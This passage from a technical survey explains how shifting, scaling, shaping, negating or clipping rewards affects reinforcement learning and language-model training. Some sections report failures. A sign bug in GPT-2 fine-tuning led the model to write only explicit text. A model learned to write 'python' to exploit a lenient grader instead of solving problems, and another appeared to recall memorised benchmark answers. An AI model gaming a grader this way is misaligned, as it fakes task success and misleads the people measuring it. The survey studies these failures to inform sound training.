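(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)).

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. The sum is therefore γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In an endless discounted task with a bounded potential, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero as n grows. In a task that ends, it is zero if the terminal states have a potential of 0. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions can't affect it because s₀ is the starting state.

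This argument holds for each path, so it also holds for averages over paths, and every policy's expected return from a given state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s). As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. This matters when training ends before reaching an optimal policy.

The condition on terminal states is easy to break. Suppose an episode can end in place A with a return of 5 or in place B with a return of 4, without discounting. If the engineer gives B a potential of 2 and A a potential of 0, B's total rises to 6 and B becomes the better choice (the starting potential lowers both totals equally). *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that this can happen whenever training splits experience into finite episodes, since an episode may stop in a state with any potential. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives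 the more general requirement that the leftover term mustn't depend on the agent's action.

Constant shifts are a special case of potential-based shaping. Suppose Φ(s) is −c/(1 − γ) in every ordinary state and 0 in the terminal states. Each ordinary step then gains c, and the last step gains c/(1 − γ). An engineer can add a constant to every reward in a discounted task that ends without changing the best policy, provided the final reward also includes the discounted total of the constants the agent would have received on later steps.

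Ng and colleagues also proved that any transformation other than potential-based shaping or positive scaling may lead to a suboptimal policy, unless the engineer assumes something more about the environment. With such an assumption, other changes can be harmless. For example, adding 1 to the reward at every step is safe in an undiscounted task where all episodes last ten steps, even though no potential that depends only on the state can produce that bonus on a path that returns to its starting state.

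Shaping is meant to change how a system learns, so the policy learned in a limited run will usually differ from the one learned without shaping. If the potential equals the optimal value of each state, the best action in every state has a shaped Q-value of 0 and all others have negative values, which makes the task much easier. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a system that starts with the potential added to its initial Q-value estimates makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards. The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy concerns expected returns, and it may not carry over to methods such as GRPO that rescale rewards within a group.

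### The full set of harmless changes

Potential-based shaping works without any knowledge of the environment. For a known environment, Skalse and colleagues described every change to the reward that preserves the set of optimal policies. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when there is a function Ψ, giving a number to each state, such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

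for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the new value of the state. The optimal actions must deliver that value in full and all the others must fall short, by any amount.

This allows drastic changes. For example, if Ψ is 0 everywhere, the new reward can be 0 for each optimal action and any negative number for every other action. A mistake that originally reduced the total reward by 0.01 can now reduce it by 1,000, and a disastrous mistake can now reduce it by only 0.01. A system that finds the optimum behaves identically under both rewards, but a system that makes mistakes may make very different ones. An engineer would also need to know the optimal actions before constructing such a reward.

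A stricter requirement is to keep all lotteries over whole paths in the same order by expected return. According to utility theory, only positive affine transformations of the return do this. Skalse and colleagues translated this result into rewards for single steps. The permitted changes are positive scaling, potential-based shaping in which all possible starting states have the same potential, and arbitrary changes to steps that the system can never reach. Shaping lowers the return of every path by the potential of its first state, so the starting states need equal potentials for all returns to shift by the same amount. If the potentials differed, paths from one starting state would lose more than paths from another, which could reverse a comparison between them. The optimal policy would stay the same, because the system doesn't choose where it starts.

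These equivalences may hold only in the environment where they were checked. Suppose an action leads to one state with a reward of 10 or to another with a reward of 0, at even odds. Replacing both rewards with 5 does not change the expected return. But if the system later moves to an environment where the action leads to the first state 90% of the time, the original reward averages 9 and the replacement still averages 5. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for every action whose transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward that gives the same Q-values as the original in the first environment can have any expected value in the second.

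### Transforming the whole return

An engineer could also add up the original rewards first and then apply a function to the total. When outcomes are certain, any strictly increasing function preserves the ranking of paths, because each path is a single outcome and the order rule applies to it. Squaring the totals of the two routes at the start of this section gives 36 and 25, so the first route still ranks higher. When a language model receives one undiscounted reward at the end of its answer, that reward is the whole return, so transforming the reward also transforms the return.

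When outcomes are uncertain, the function expresses an attitude to risk, as it does for a single gamble. Spreading the gamble over time adds a difficulty, because the best action can depend on how much reward the system has already collected. In the earlier choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10, with the square root of the total as the objective, a system with nothing so far should take the sure 4. If it already has 10, the sure option gives √14, or 3.74, while the gamble gives an average of √10 and √20, or 3.82, so it should gamble. The best choice changes when the system has collected exactly 2.25.

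The environment's current state doesn't include that running total, so a policy that depends only on the state can't make the switch. The Bellman equation, which assigns each state one best continuation, also doesn't hold for this objective.

An exponential function avoids the difficulty. If the system has already collected x and will collect G, then

exp(λ(x + G)) = exp(λx) × exp(λG).

The first factor is positive and the same for every option, so it can't change which option is best. The certainty equivalent, the sure amount the system values as highly as the gamble, is (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)]. The system seeks risk when λ is positive and avoids it when λ is negative. As λ approaches 0, the certainty equivalent approaches the ordinary mean. With λ = −0.2, the gamble is worth a sure 2.83, so the system prefers the sure 4 however much it already has.

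Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, studied preferences that ignore the past in this way. They proved that such preferences always have a utility in which each step adds an amount and multiplies the utility of everything that follows. The exponential fits this form. Writing u(G) for (exp(λG) − 1)/λ, a first step with reward r gives

u(r + G) = u(r) + exp(λr) × u(G).

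The multiplier is 1 only when λ is 0 or the step has no reward. An engineer who replaced each reward r with u(r) and added up the results as usual would leave out the multipliers, and would again be transforming each step's reward separately.

### Which objectives dynamic programming can optimise

Dynamic programming solves a task by working backwards from the last step, finding the best action at each step given the choices already made for later steps. Many learning algorithms approximate this procedure. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved that the only continuous objectives dynamic programming can optimise exactly in undiscounted tasks of fixed maximum length are the expected return, the exponential utilities, and any objective that ranks return distributions in the same way as one of these.

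Working backwards requires two properties. One is that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery mustn't reverse their order. Ranking lotteries by their median violates this. A lottery with a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 10 has a median of 0, so it ranks below a sure 1. But suppose the system faces this choice with a probability of 55% and otherwise receives 20. Over the whole episode, taking the sure 1 gives a median of 1, and taking the lottery gives a median of 10. The action with the higher median at the later step therefore gives the lower median over the whole episode.

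Together with continuity, this property implies that the objective is the expected value of some function f of the return, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The other property is that adding the same amount to both lotteries mustn't reverse their order, since the reward collected so far shouldn't affect the next decision. Shifting by x must therefore turn f into a positive affine transformation of itself:

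f(x + G) = a(x) f(G) + b(x), with a(x) positive.

If f is smooth, differentiating with respect to G gives f′(x + G) = a(x) f′(G). Increasing G by x therefore multiplies the slope of f by a(x), whatever the value of G. The slope must then be either constant, which makes f linear, or exponential, which makes f exponential.

Discounting removes the exponential from the list. After t steps, the remaining return G adds γᵗG to the total, so the system behaves as if λ had shrunk to γᵗλ. With λ = −0.2 and γ = 0.9, a system should take the sure 4 over the gamble at the start, but after nine steps it should prefer the gamble. A backward calculation can account for this, but the resulting policy depends on the time as well as the state.

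*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) uses an older formulation that keeps the attitude to risk constant. It applies the exponential adjustment at each step to the value of the next state, rather than once to the discounted total. In the paper's example, a safe action gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state that gives a reward of −10 at every step forever, a discounted total of −100 with γ = 0.9. Under ordinary expected return, the risky action is slightly better, with a value of 0.917 compared with 0.826 for the safe action. With the exponential adjustment, the risky action's value falls to −47.59, while the safe action's value is 0.

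### Keeping the running total

Marthe and colleagues' proof shows that these limits also apply to distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the whole distribution of returns instead of the mean. A distribution makes it possible to estimate other measures of a fixed policy, such as the average of its worst 10% of returns, but it doesn't allow working backwards to optimise any additional objectives exactly. The benefits that researchers have seen from distributional methods, such as more stable learning, must have another cause.

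The state is missing the running total of rewards. If the state includes it, a system maximising the expected square root of its total reward can take the sure 4 when the running total is below 2.25 and gamble when it is above. Researchers have known this remedy for years, but it adds a continuous quantity to the state and can require a lot of computation.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) combine the two ideas in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They call the running total the stock, and update it by adding each new reward and dividing by the discount factor, which keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. With the stock in the state, distributional dynamic programming can optimise many further objectives, including other expected utilities, the average of the worst returns, and keeping a total close to a target. Classic dynamic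 programming cannot optimise some of these, even with the stock.

In discounted tasks, the method needs an objective whose preferences don't change when the discount factor rescales all the totals. The square root meets this requirement, but the exponential doesn't. For the square root, √(γx) = √γ × √x, and the constant factor √γ cancels out of every comparison.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a deep-learning agent on these principles and tested it on small grid worlds and the Atari game Pong. They could make a single trained agent aim for different final scores in Pong by changing the initial stock, whereas an ordinary agent would always try to win by as much as possible.

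## Decreasing functions and reversed rewards

Putting a minus sign in front of every reward also puts one in front of every return and every expected return. If policy A used to beat policy B by 3 points, it now loses by 3. The optimal policy under the negated reward is therefore the worst policy by the original measure. Writing G for the return,

max E[−G] = −min E[G],

where the maximum and minimum are over all policies. This holds with or without chance, and for any number of steps. It also holds when episodes have different lengths, because the zero rewards that follow the end of an episode are still zero after negation. In the Bellman equation, a negative multiplier turns the maximum over next actions into a minimum, as the short derivation *Optimal value function of scaled rewards* shows.

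### Decreasing functions other than negation

Applying a strictly decreasing function to a reward is equivalent to negating the reward and then applying an increasing function. Negation reverses the order of the rewards, and the increasing function can change the gaps between them. When outcomes are uncertain, the change in the gaps can cancel the effect of the reversal.

In the earlier choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10, the gamble has the higher expected reward, 5 against 4. Negating the reward gives −5 for the gamble and −4 for the sure option, so the sure option becomes optimal. Applying −√r to the original reward instead gives an expected value of −1.58 for the gamble and −2 for the sure option, so the gamble is still optimal even though this function also reverses the order of all three outcomes.

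The same can happen with sums. One route gives rewards of 3 and 3, and another gives 5 and 0, so the first has the higher return, 6 compared with 5. Negating each reward makes the second route better, with a return of −5 compared with −6. Replacing each reward r with −r² instead gives returns of −18 and −25, so the first route is still better.

Only functions of the form −cr + d, with c positive, reverse every comparison between lotteries. This follows from applying the uniqueness result for utilities to −r. But if one policy dominates another, every decreasing function reverses their ranking. With a right-or-wrong reward, every decreasing function has the form −cr + d on the reward's two values, so a sign error makes a policy that is never right the best one. There are usually many ways to be wrong, and all of them get the same reward.

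### A sign error in training a language model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a sign error that happened by accident at OpenAI. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices to give each continuation a score r. The full reward also included a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model:

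R = r − β log(π/ρ),

where π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the continuation.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They note that this would usually produce incoherent text. Negating the whole of R gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for text that the starting model would be unlikely to write. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The paper doesn't give the faulty formula, though its account makes sense if the two flips cancelled for the penalty and left −r − β log(π/ρ). Training then pushed the score down while keeping the text close to natural language.

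The penalty kept the text fluent. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on an automatic sentiment score with the correct sign but without the penalty, it wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

Labellers had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit or offensive continuations, even cheerful ones. With the sign flipped, those low scores became high rewards, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving any labeller the ability to stop a run that was going wrong, as Toyota's Andon cord does for factory workers.

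A reversed reward favours whatever had the lowest score. Here the reward was for "positive and happy" text, but the lowest score went to explicit text rather than sad text, because of an instruction meant to keep explicit text out.

### The optimum and the training run

The reversal result describes the optimum of the objective. The model a training run produces also depends on the starting model, the data and the algorithm.

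Negating the rewards exactly reverses a single policy-gradient update from the same samples, because it negates every advantage. This includes the advantages in GRPO, where a reward model that misranks only some of a group's answers is enough to harm training. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *GRRM* that any such inversion produces gradients that mislead training.

The effect of many updates depends on where the policy starts. For the policy that chooses between two answers with rewards of 3 and 1, one gradient step on the negated rewards lowers the better answer's probability from 50% to 27%, a fall as large as the earlier rise to 73%. If that probability starts at 99%, the first step lowers it only to 98.96%, and after 25 steps it is still about 89%, because the worse answer comes up so rarely that training has little to reinforce. A short run would therefore end with a policy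 that nearly always gives the better answer, even though the optimum under the negated rewards is never to give it.

### Negated rewards and recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions of its own. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard sets of recordings with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negatives of the true rewards. They used five algorithms to train about 16,000 agents on simulated robots.

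On Hopper, the one-legged robot that has to stay up, an algorithm called ATAC trained with these wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had produced the recordings. It sometimes did better than when it was trained with the true rewards. The robot also stayed up for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged it to.

Part of the explanation is that offline algorithms are usually pessimistic. They give a low value to any action that leads outside the recorded situations, because the data doesn't show what would happen there. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward in its data, subject to staying within the recorded situations in the long run. They call this a survival instinct.

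The rest of the explanation is that Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, so a policy that stays within the data must keep the robot from falling. Among the policies that stay within the data, a negated reward still favours the one with the lowest true return, but this does little harm if even that policy is good.

When training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final steps of recordings that ended in a fall, which probably helped. Hopper's true rewards are mostly positive, so negating them would normally make a quick fall followed by zeros attractive. Without those final steps, the data contained no evidence that falling would end the negative rewards.

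The effect disappeared when the data allowed bad behaviour. On HalfCheetah, a running robot whose recordings all last 1,000 steps, training with wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the recordings. In one set that mixed mediocre and expert runs, performance got worse as the reward moved further from the true one. When the HalfCheetah recordings came only from experts, all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards, since staying within the data meant acting like an expert. Results also depended on the algorithm, and CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on most recordings of a two-legged walker, except the expert ones.

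A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has used its reward. Li and colleagues recommend also training on wrong rewards, to measure how much of the score comes from the data. They warn that if the recordings favour behaviour the user doesn't want, even the correct reward may not produce the right policy.

### Incorrect and random rewards in mathematics

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found something similar in language models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each run used a different reward of 0 or 1:

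| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random, with probability 0.5) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, as the prompt requested | 13.8 |

To reward incorrect answers, Shao and colleagues took the questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded only answers that matched it. This was not a negation of the reward for correct answers, because every other wrong answer got 0, just as a correct answer did. They suggest that many of the rewarded answers were close to the truth, so the reward still reinforced mostly sound reasoning. The reward also required a final answer that the checking program could read.

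The gains depended heavily on the model. Some models write Python code in the middle of a solution and then write down its predicted output without running it, a habit that Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the use of code reasoning before training.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers with code | Accuracy with / without code | Result of rewarding incorrect answers |
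|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 65% | 61% / 28% | large gain |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 92% | 40% / 62% | clear gain |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 98% | 21% / 40% | decline |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 0% | – | little change |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 0% | – | no clear gain |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is more accurate when it writes code, and training with almost any reward raised its use of code to 90% of answers or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" was enough to raise its accuracy to 64.4%, while the same opening cut the Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. So part of the gain from training came from Qwen's existing habit of writing code. That habit can't explain the whole gain, because the reward for incorrect answers worked just as well on MATH-500 when Shao and colleagues also withheld it from any answer containing Python.

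### Why random rewards might help

The effect of random rewards is harder to explain, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards should raise each answer's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one batch of answers can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word).

With a typical limit of 20%, a token that starts at 90% can't reach the upper limit, since that would be 108%. It can fall below the lower limit of 72%, where clipping blocks further pushes down but not pushes up. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier, whatever the rewards. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, and separate runs improved or worsened by chance. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they give clipping as the main explanation and add that large gains from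 random rewards may not reflect a genuine improvement in ability.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu dispute the size of the gains. They compared this and similar papers with official and standardised results, and argued that the papers had measured the models' starting scores too low. Graphcore's summary of the study, *Spurious Rewards*, gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score as 49.4% in the study and 64.3% in the comparison results. If the higher figure and the final scores are both right, the gain shrinks to about 14 points for rewarding correct answers, 9 for rewarding incorrect ones and 6 or 7 for random rewards.

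The model may also have seen the test questions during training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic grading, cite an experiment in which models had to complete MATH-500 questions from the first part of each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on wrong rewards switches Qwen models from reasoning to recalling stored answers. The original results partly fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the cutoff for the models' training data, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

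Leaked answers can't explain all the gains, though, because *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found gains outside contaminated settings. The paper argues that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that those rewards could reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using newly generated arithmetic problems and two versions of OLMo-2. One version was saved before a later training stage on more selective data, and the other shortly after that stage began. Both then trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which version had written the answers, and the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. The same number of wrong answers were rewarded by chance for both, so the difference must come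 from the starting model.

The best of the later version's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%. But random rewards push each run in an arbitrary direction, so the best result is partly luck, and the averages are a better guide.

### How much error reverses the objective

Automatic graders make mistakes, and enough of them can reverse a reward. Let a be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer, and b the probability that it rejects a right one. If these probabilities don't otherwise depend on the answer, the expected reward is a for a wrong answer and 1 − b for a right one. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

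a + (1 − a − b)y.

This is a positive affine transformation of the true reward when a + b is below 1, so the optimal policy stays the same. When a + b equals 1, the reward contains no information about correctness. When a + b is above 1, the reward decreases with correctness, so the optimal policy is to be wrong every time.

Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation match this prediction: models learned below the threshold and collapsed above it. In another experiment they cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% it reached with no rewards flipped. With 50% flipped, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though a + b was only 0.6.

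The calculation fails when the errors depend on something the model can control. In one controlled test, accuracy was 0.6% with a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate grader. The model could earn the reward every time by writing that word, so solving the problem earned no extra reward.

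## How reward scale affects the learning process

For the policy that chooses between two answers with rewards of 3 and 1, multiplying both rewards by ten made a single gradient step much larger but left the optimal policy unchanged. The reason lies in the formula for the update. If the rewards and the baseline both grow by a factor c, so does every advantage, and

step size × (c × advantage) × ∇ log π(action) = (c × step size) × advantage × ∇ log π(action).

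For a plain policy gradient, multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as multiplying the step size (or learning rate) by c. Making the rewards ten times larger and the step size ten times smaller therefore leaves the training run unchanged.

Because training in practice estimates the gradient from samples, a larger update can also lead the policy to favor a worse answer. Suppose the policy chooses between two answers and has one parameter, the log-odds of the better one. It learns from one sampled answer at a time, with no baseline and a step size of 1. If the first sample is the worse answer and its reward is 1, the better answer's probability falls from 50% to 38%. With rewards 10 times as large, it falls to 0.7%, and the policy will then probably keep sampling the worse answer and reinforcing it.

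### Why Adam cancels most of the scale

Most deep-learning systems replace plain gradient steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter. It keeps a running average m of the parameter's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the parameter by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient grows by c, then m and √v both grow by c, and the update hardly changes.

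This protection fails at small scales because of the constant ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a steady gradient of 10⁻³, the ratio is 0.999. If the gradient becomes 1,000 times smaller, the ratio falls to 0.5. If it becomes a million times smaller, the ratio falls to 0.001 and learning almost stops. Large gradients don't cause this problem.

*Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in an agent that played Atari games, where training losses can differ by ten orders of magnitude from one game to another. With ε = 10⁻³, losses above about 1 produced updates of roughly the same size, and smaller losses produced smaller updates. A similar agent trained with plain gradient descent played about as well as chance at every learning rate tested.

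Adam also takes time to adjust when the scale changes during a run. With common settings, v averages over about 1,000 updates and m over about 10. If a steady gradient suddenly becomes 1,000 times larger, perhaps because a game agent has reached a level with much larger rewards, Adam's steps grow to more than six times their usual size within a dozen updates. If the gradient becomes 1,000 times smaller, √v takes roughly 14,000 updates to shrink to match, and the steps are too small until then.

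### What brings the scale back

Engineers often clip gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed limit to that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and two batches of data give gradients of length 0.1 and 0.4, so the second batch counts four times as much. Making the rewards ten times larger raises the lengths to 1 and 4. Clipping then shrinks both to 0.5, so the batches count equally. The Adam optimizer can't undo this, because clipping happens before Adam rescales the gradients.

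Reward scale also affects learning through the critic, a network that many agents train to estimate the expected return, often as a baseline. The critic usually minimises a squared error, so early in training, while its outputs are near zero, its gradients are proportional to the scale of the rewards. The policy's gradients may not grow with the rewards, because Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method, usually normalises the advantages in each batch to a fixed scale.

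Suppose the policy's gradient and the critic's gradient each have length 0.3 and are at right angles. Their sum has length 0.42, which is under the clipping limit of 0.5. If rewards are 100 times larger, the critic's gradient grows to length 30 while the policy's stays at 0.3. Clipping then divides both by about 60, which shrinks the policy's gradient to 0.005. In layers that the policy and critic share, Adam rescales only the sum of the two gradients, so it can't restore their relative sizes.

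Larger rewards also mean that the critic's estimates have to change more during training. With a learning rate of 0.00025, Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about 0.00025 per update. If the critic could adjust its output only through a single bias weight (in practice many weights move at once), it would need 4,000 updates to raise the output by 1 and 4 million to raise it by 1,000. Schaul and colleagues found a delay of this kind in the game Skiing, which gives a large negative reward at every step. The critic's average estimate could take 500 million frames of play to become accurate. Starting the bias near the average return made learning faster, and the agent passed human level after about 2 billion frames.

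If exploration settings stay fixed, rescaling the reward can also change the best policy. Policy-gradient methods often add a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. For a single choice and a bonus of weight w, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(reward / w). With w = 0.01 and two actions whose rewards differ by 0.05, the best policy chooses the better action 99.3% of the time. If the rewards become ten times smaller, it does so only 62% of the time. Reward scale has no such effect on an agent that explores by taking a random action 5% of the time.

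The same thing happens with any fixed amount that an engineer has matched to the rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pay each other to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better by cooperating. Suppose the payoffs are −1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, and 0 for the defector and −3 for the cooperator if only one defects. An existing method that uses fixed payments then needs a payment of at least 1. If all the payoffs become ten times larger, it needs at least 10, so the old payment fails even though the dilemma is the same. The 2026 paper instead calculates payments from differences between the agents' rewards, so the payments grow with the payoffs.

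### Constant shifts and baselines

Adding a constant to every reward has the same effect on a policy gradient as lowering the baseline by that constant. When the data come from the current policy (on-policy data), a constant baseline b contributes

Σ π(a) × b × ∇ log π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a) = 0

to the expected gradient. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0.

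Individual updates still depend on b. The table returns to the policy with one parameter, even odds, and rewards of 3 and 1.

| Baseline | Update after the better answer | Update after the worse answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −10 | +6.5 | −5.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

In the last row, both rewards are 10 higher but the baseline is still 0. The average update is correct, but half of the updates are large and in the wrong direction.

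Researchers have usually explained baselines as a way to reduce this noise. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that a baseline can also determine which policy learning converges to. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant whose steps don't shrink as the policy becomes more certain. In their simplest test, a policy chose between two options with rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline was −1. Subtracting the baseline gives adjusted rewards of 2 and 1. Both are positive, so whichever option the policy samples becomes more likely.

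The experiment consisted of 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy got stuck on the worse option in 5% of trials at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Multiplying the rewards and the baseline by a constant greater than 1 would have had the same effect as multiplying the step size by that constant. With a baseline between 0 and 1, every update makes the better option more likely, whichever option the policy samples.

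Gradient noise doesn't fully explain how a baseline affects learning. In a problem with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the least noisy one. The two give equally noisy gradients, but some runs with the lower baseline settled on the option worth 0.7, while every run with the higher one reached the best option. They also proved that even the least noisy baseline can lead to a worse option, while a noisier baseline between the top two rewards always leads to the best one.

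In a grid of four rooms, the agent had to pass nearby goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 to reach one worth 1. It again did worse with low baselines, and with the lowest baseline it ended up unable to reach any goal.

These failures are partly due to the natural gradient's large steps. For the ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues proved that learning eventually reaches the better of two options, though with a negative baseline it can stay near the worse one for a long time. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient also reaches the best policy if the baseline is the policy's current expected reward. This baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, and the noise remains unbounded with or without it. Adding a constant to every reward raises this baseline by the same amount, so the constant cancels out.

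### Shifts when the data come from another policy

Training often reuses answers from an older version of the model or from a different model, which makes the data off-policy. The cancellation then fails. If μ is the policy that produced the data, lowering the baseline by δ adds

δ × Σ μ(a) ∇ log π(a)

to the expected update. This is the gradient for imitating μ, so the shift adds ordinary supervised training on the data, as *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) points out.

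*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) derives the final policy that such training produces. If no reward is below the baseline V, the final probability of each answer is proportional to μ(answer) × (reward − V). Suppose V = 0 and the data contain two answers equally often, with rewards of 3 and 1. The policy ends up giving the better answer 75% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards before training lowers this to 54%, while subtracting 1 instead raises it to 100%.

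Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 changes what the method learns, even though the two schemes are positive affine transformations of each other when right answers score +1. If wrong answers score 0, the method imitates the right answers and ignores the wrong ones. Scoring them −1 also makes the method reduce the probability of wrong answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that the objective then has no upper limit, because the policy can keep increasing it by driving the probability of any one recorded wrong answer towards zero.

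The trained policy changes abruptly when the baseline reaches the average reward in the data. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and make up 10%, 60% and 30% of the data, so the average reward is 0.58. With a baseline of 0, the trained policy gives the best answer 17% of the time and the second best 83%. If the engineer collects new data from this policy and repeats the process, the odds of the best answer over the second best rise by a quarter each round, so the policy eventually gives the best answer almost every time. With a baseline of 0.58, the trained policy gives only the second-best answer, which is far more common in the original data, and the data for later rounds never includes the best one.

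Arnal and colleagues found a similar boundary when training Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems. They sampled eight answers per problem, subtracted the group's average reward and a constant shift from each reward, and updated the model that generated the answers only once every 250 steps. All seven runs with a shift of zero collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 kept training stable. Adding a constant to the raw rewards would have made no difference, because the group's average would have changed by the same amount.

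Many off-policy methods weight each sample by π(a)/μ(a), which corrects for the difference between the policies and makes the expected effect of a constant baseline zero again. Arnal and colleagues left these weights out because they can be very noisy, so their advice to use a slightly low baseline may not apply to methods that include the weights.

### Shifts in Q-learning

Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In an endless discounted task, adding a constant b to every reward is a form of potential-based shaping, so by Wiewiora's result it has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and lowering the starting estimates by b/(1 − γ). With b = −0.5 and γ = 0.99, estimates that start at 0 behave as if they had started at +50. *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended this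 result to deep networks.

After a negative shift, untried actions look better than they are. Each action's estimated value falls as the agent tries it, so the agent moves on to others. After a positive shift, untried actions look bad, so the agent stays with the ones it has tried.

Sun and colleagues' experiments mostly fit this account. Shifting the reward by −0.5 helped a Q-learning agent on five exploration tasks. A popular curiosity bonus, which rewards unfamiliar situations with an amount between 0 and 1, made the same agent worse. The bonus helped once the researchers subtracted 1 or 1.5 from it, making it negative. When agents learned from fixed recordings, where caution is useful, a positive shift improved two standard algorithms and a negative shift harmed them.

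Starting with more optimistic value estimates doesn't always help learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with shaping rewards that made every optimal action worth exactly 0. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but learning didn't converge within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or +1. Müller and Kudenko also point out that Sun and colleagues' argument leaves out terminal states, where the same shift can change the optimal policy.

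### Clipping and compressing rewards

DQN, the deep Q-learning agent that learned to play Atari games in 2015, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping limits the size of the errors across very different games, but it can change the optimal policy. An agent that can collect either one reward of 100 or three rewards of 1 should take the 100, but after clipping it should take the three small rewards.

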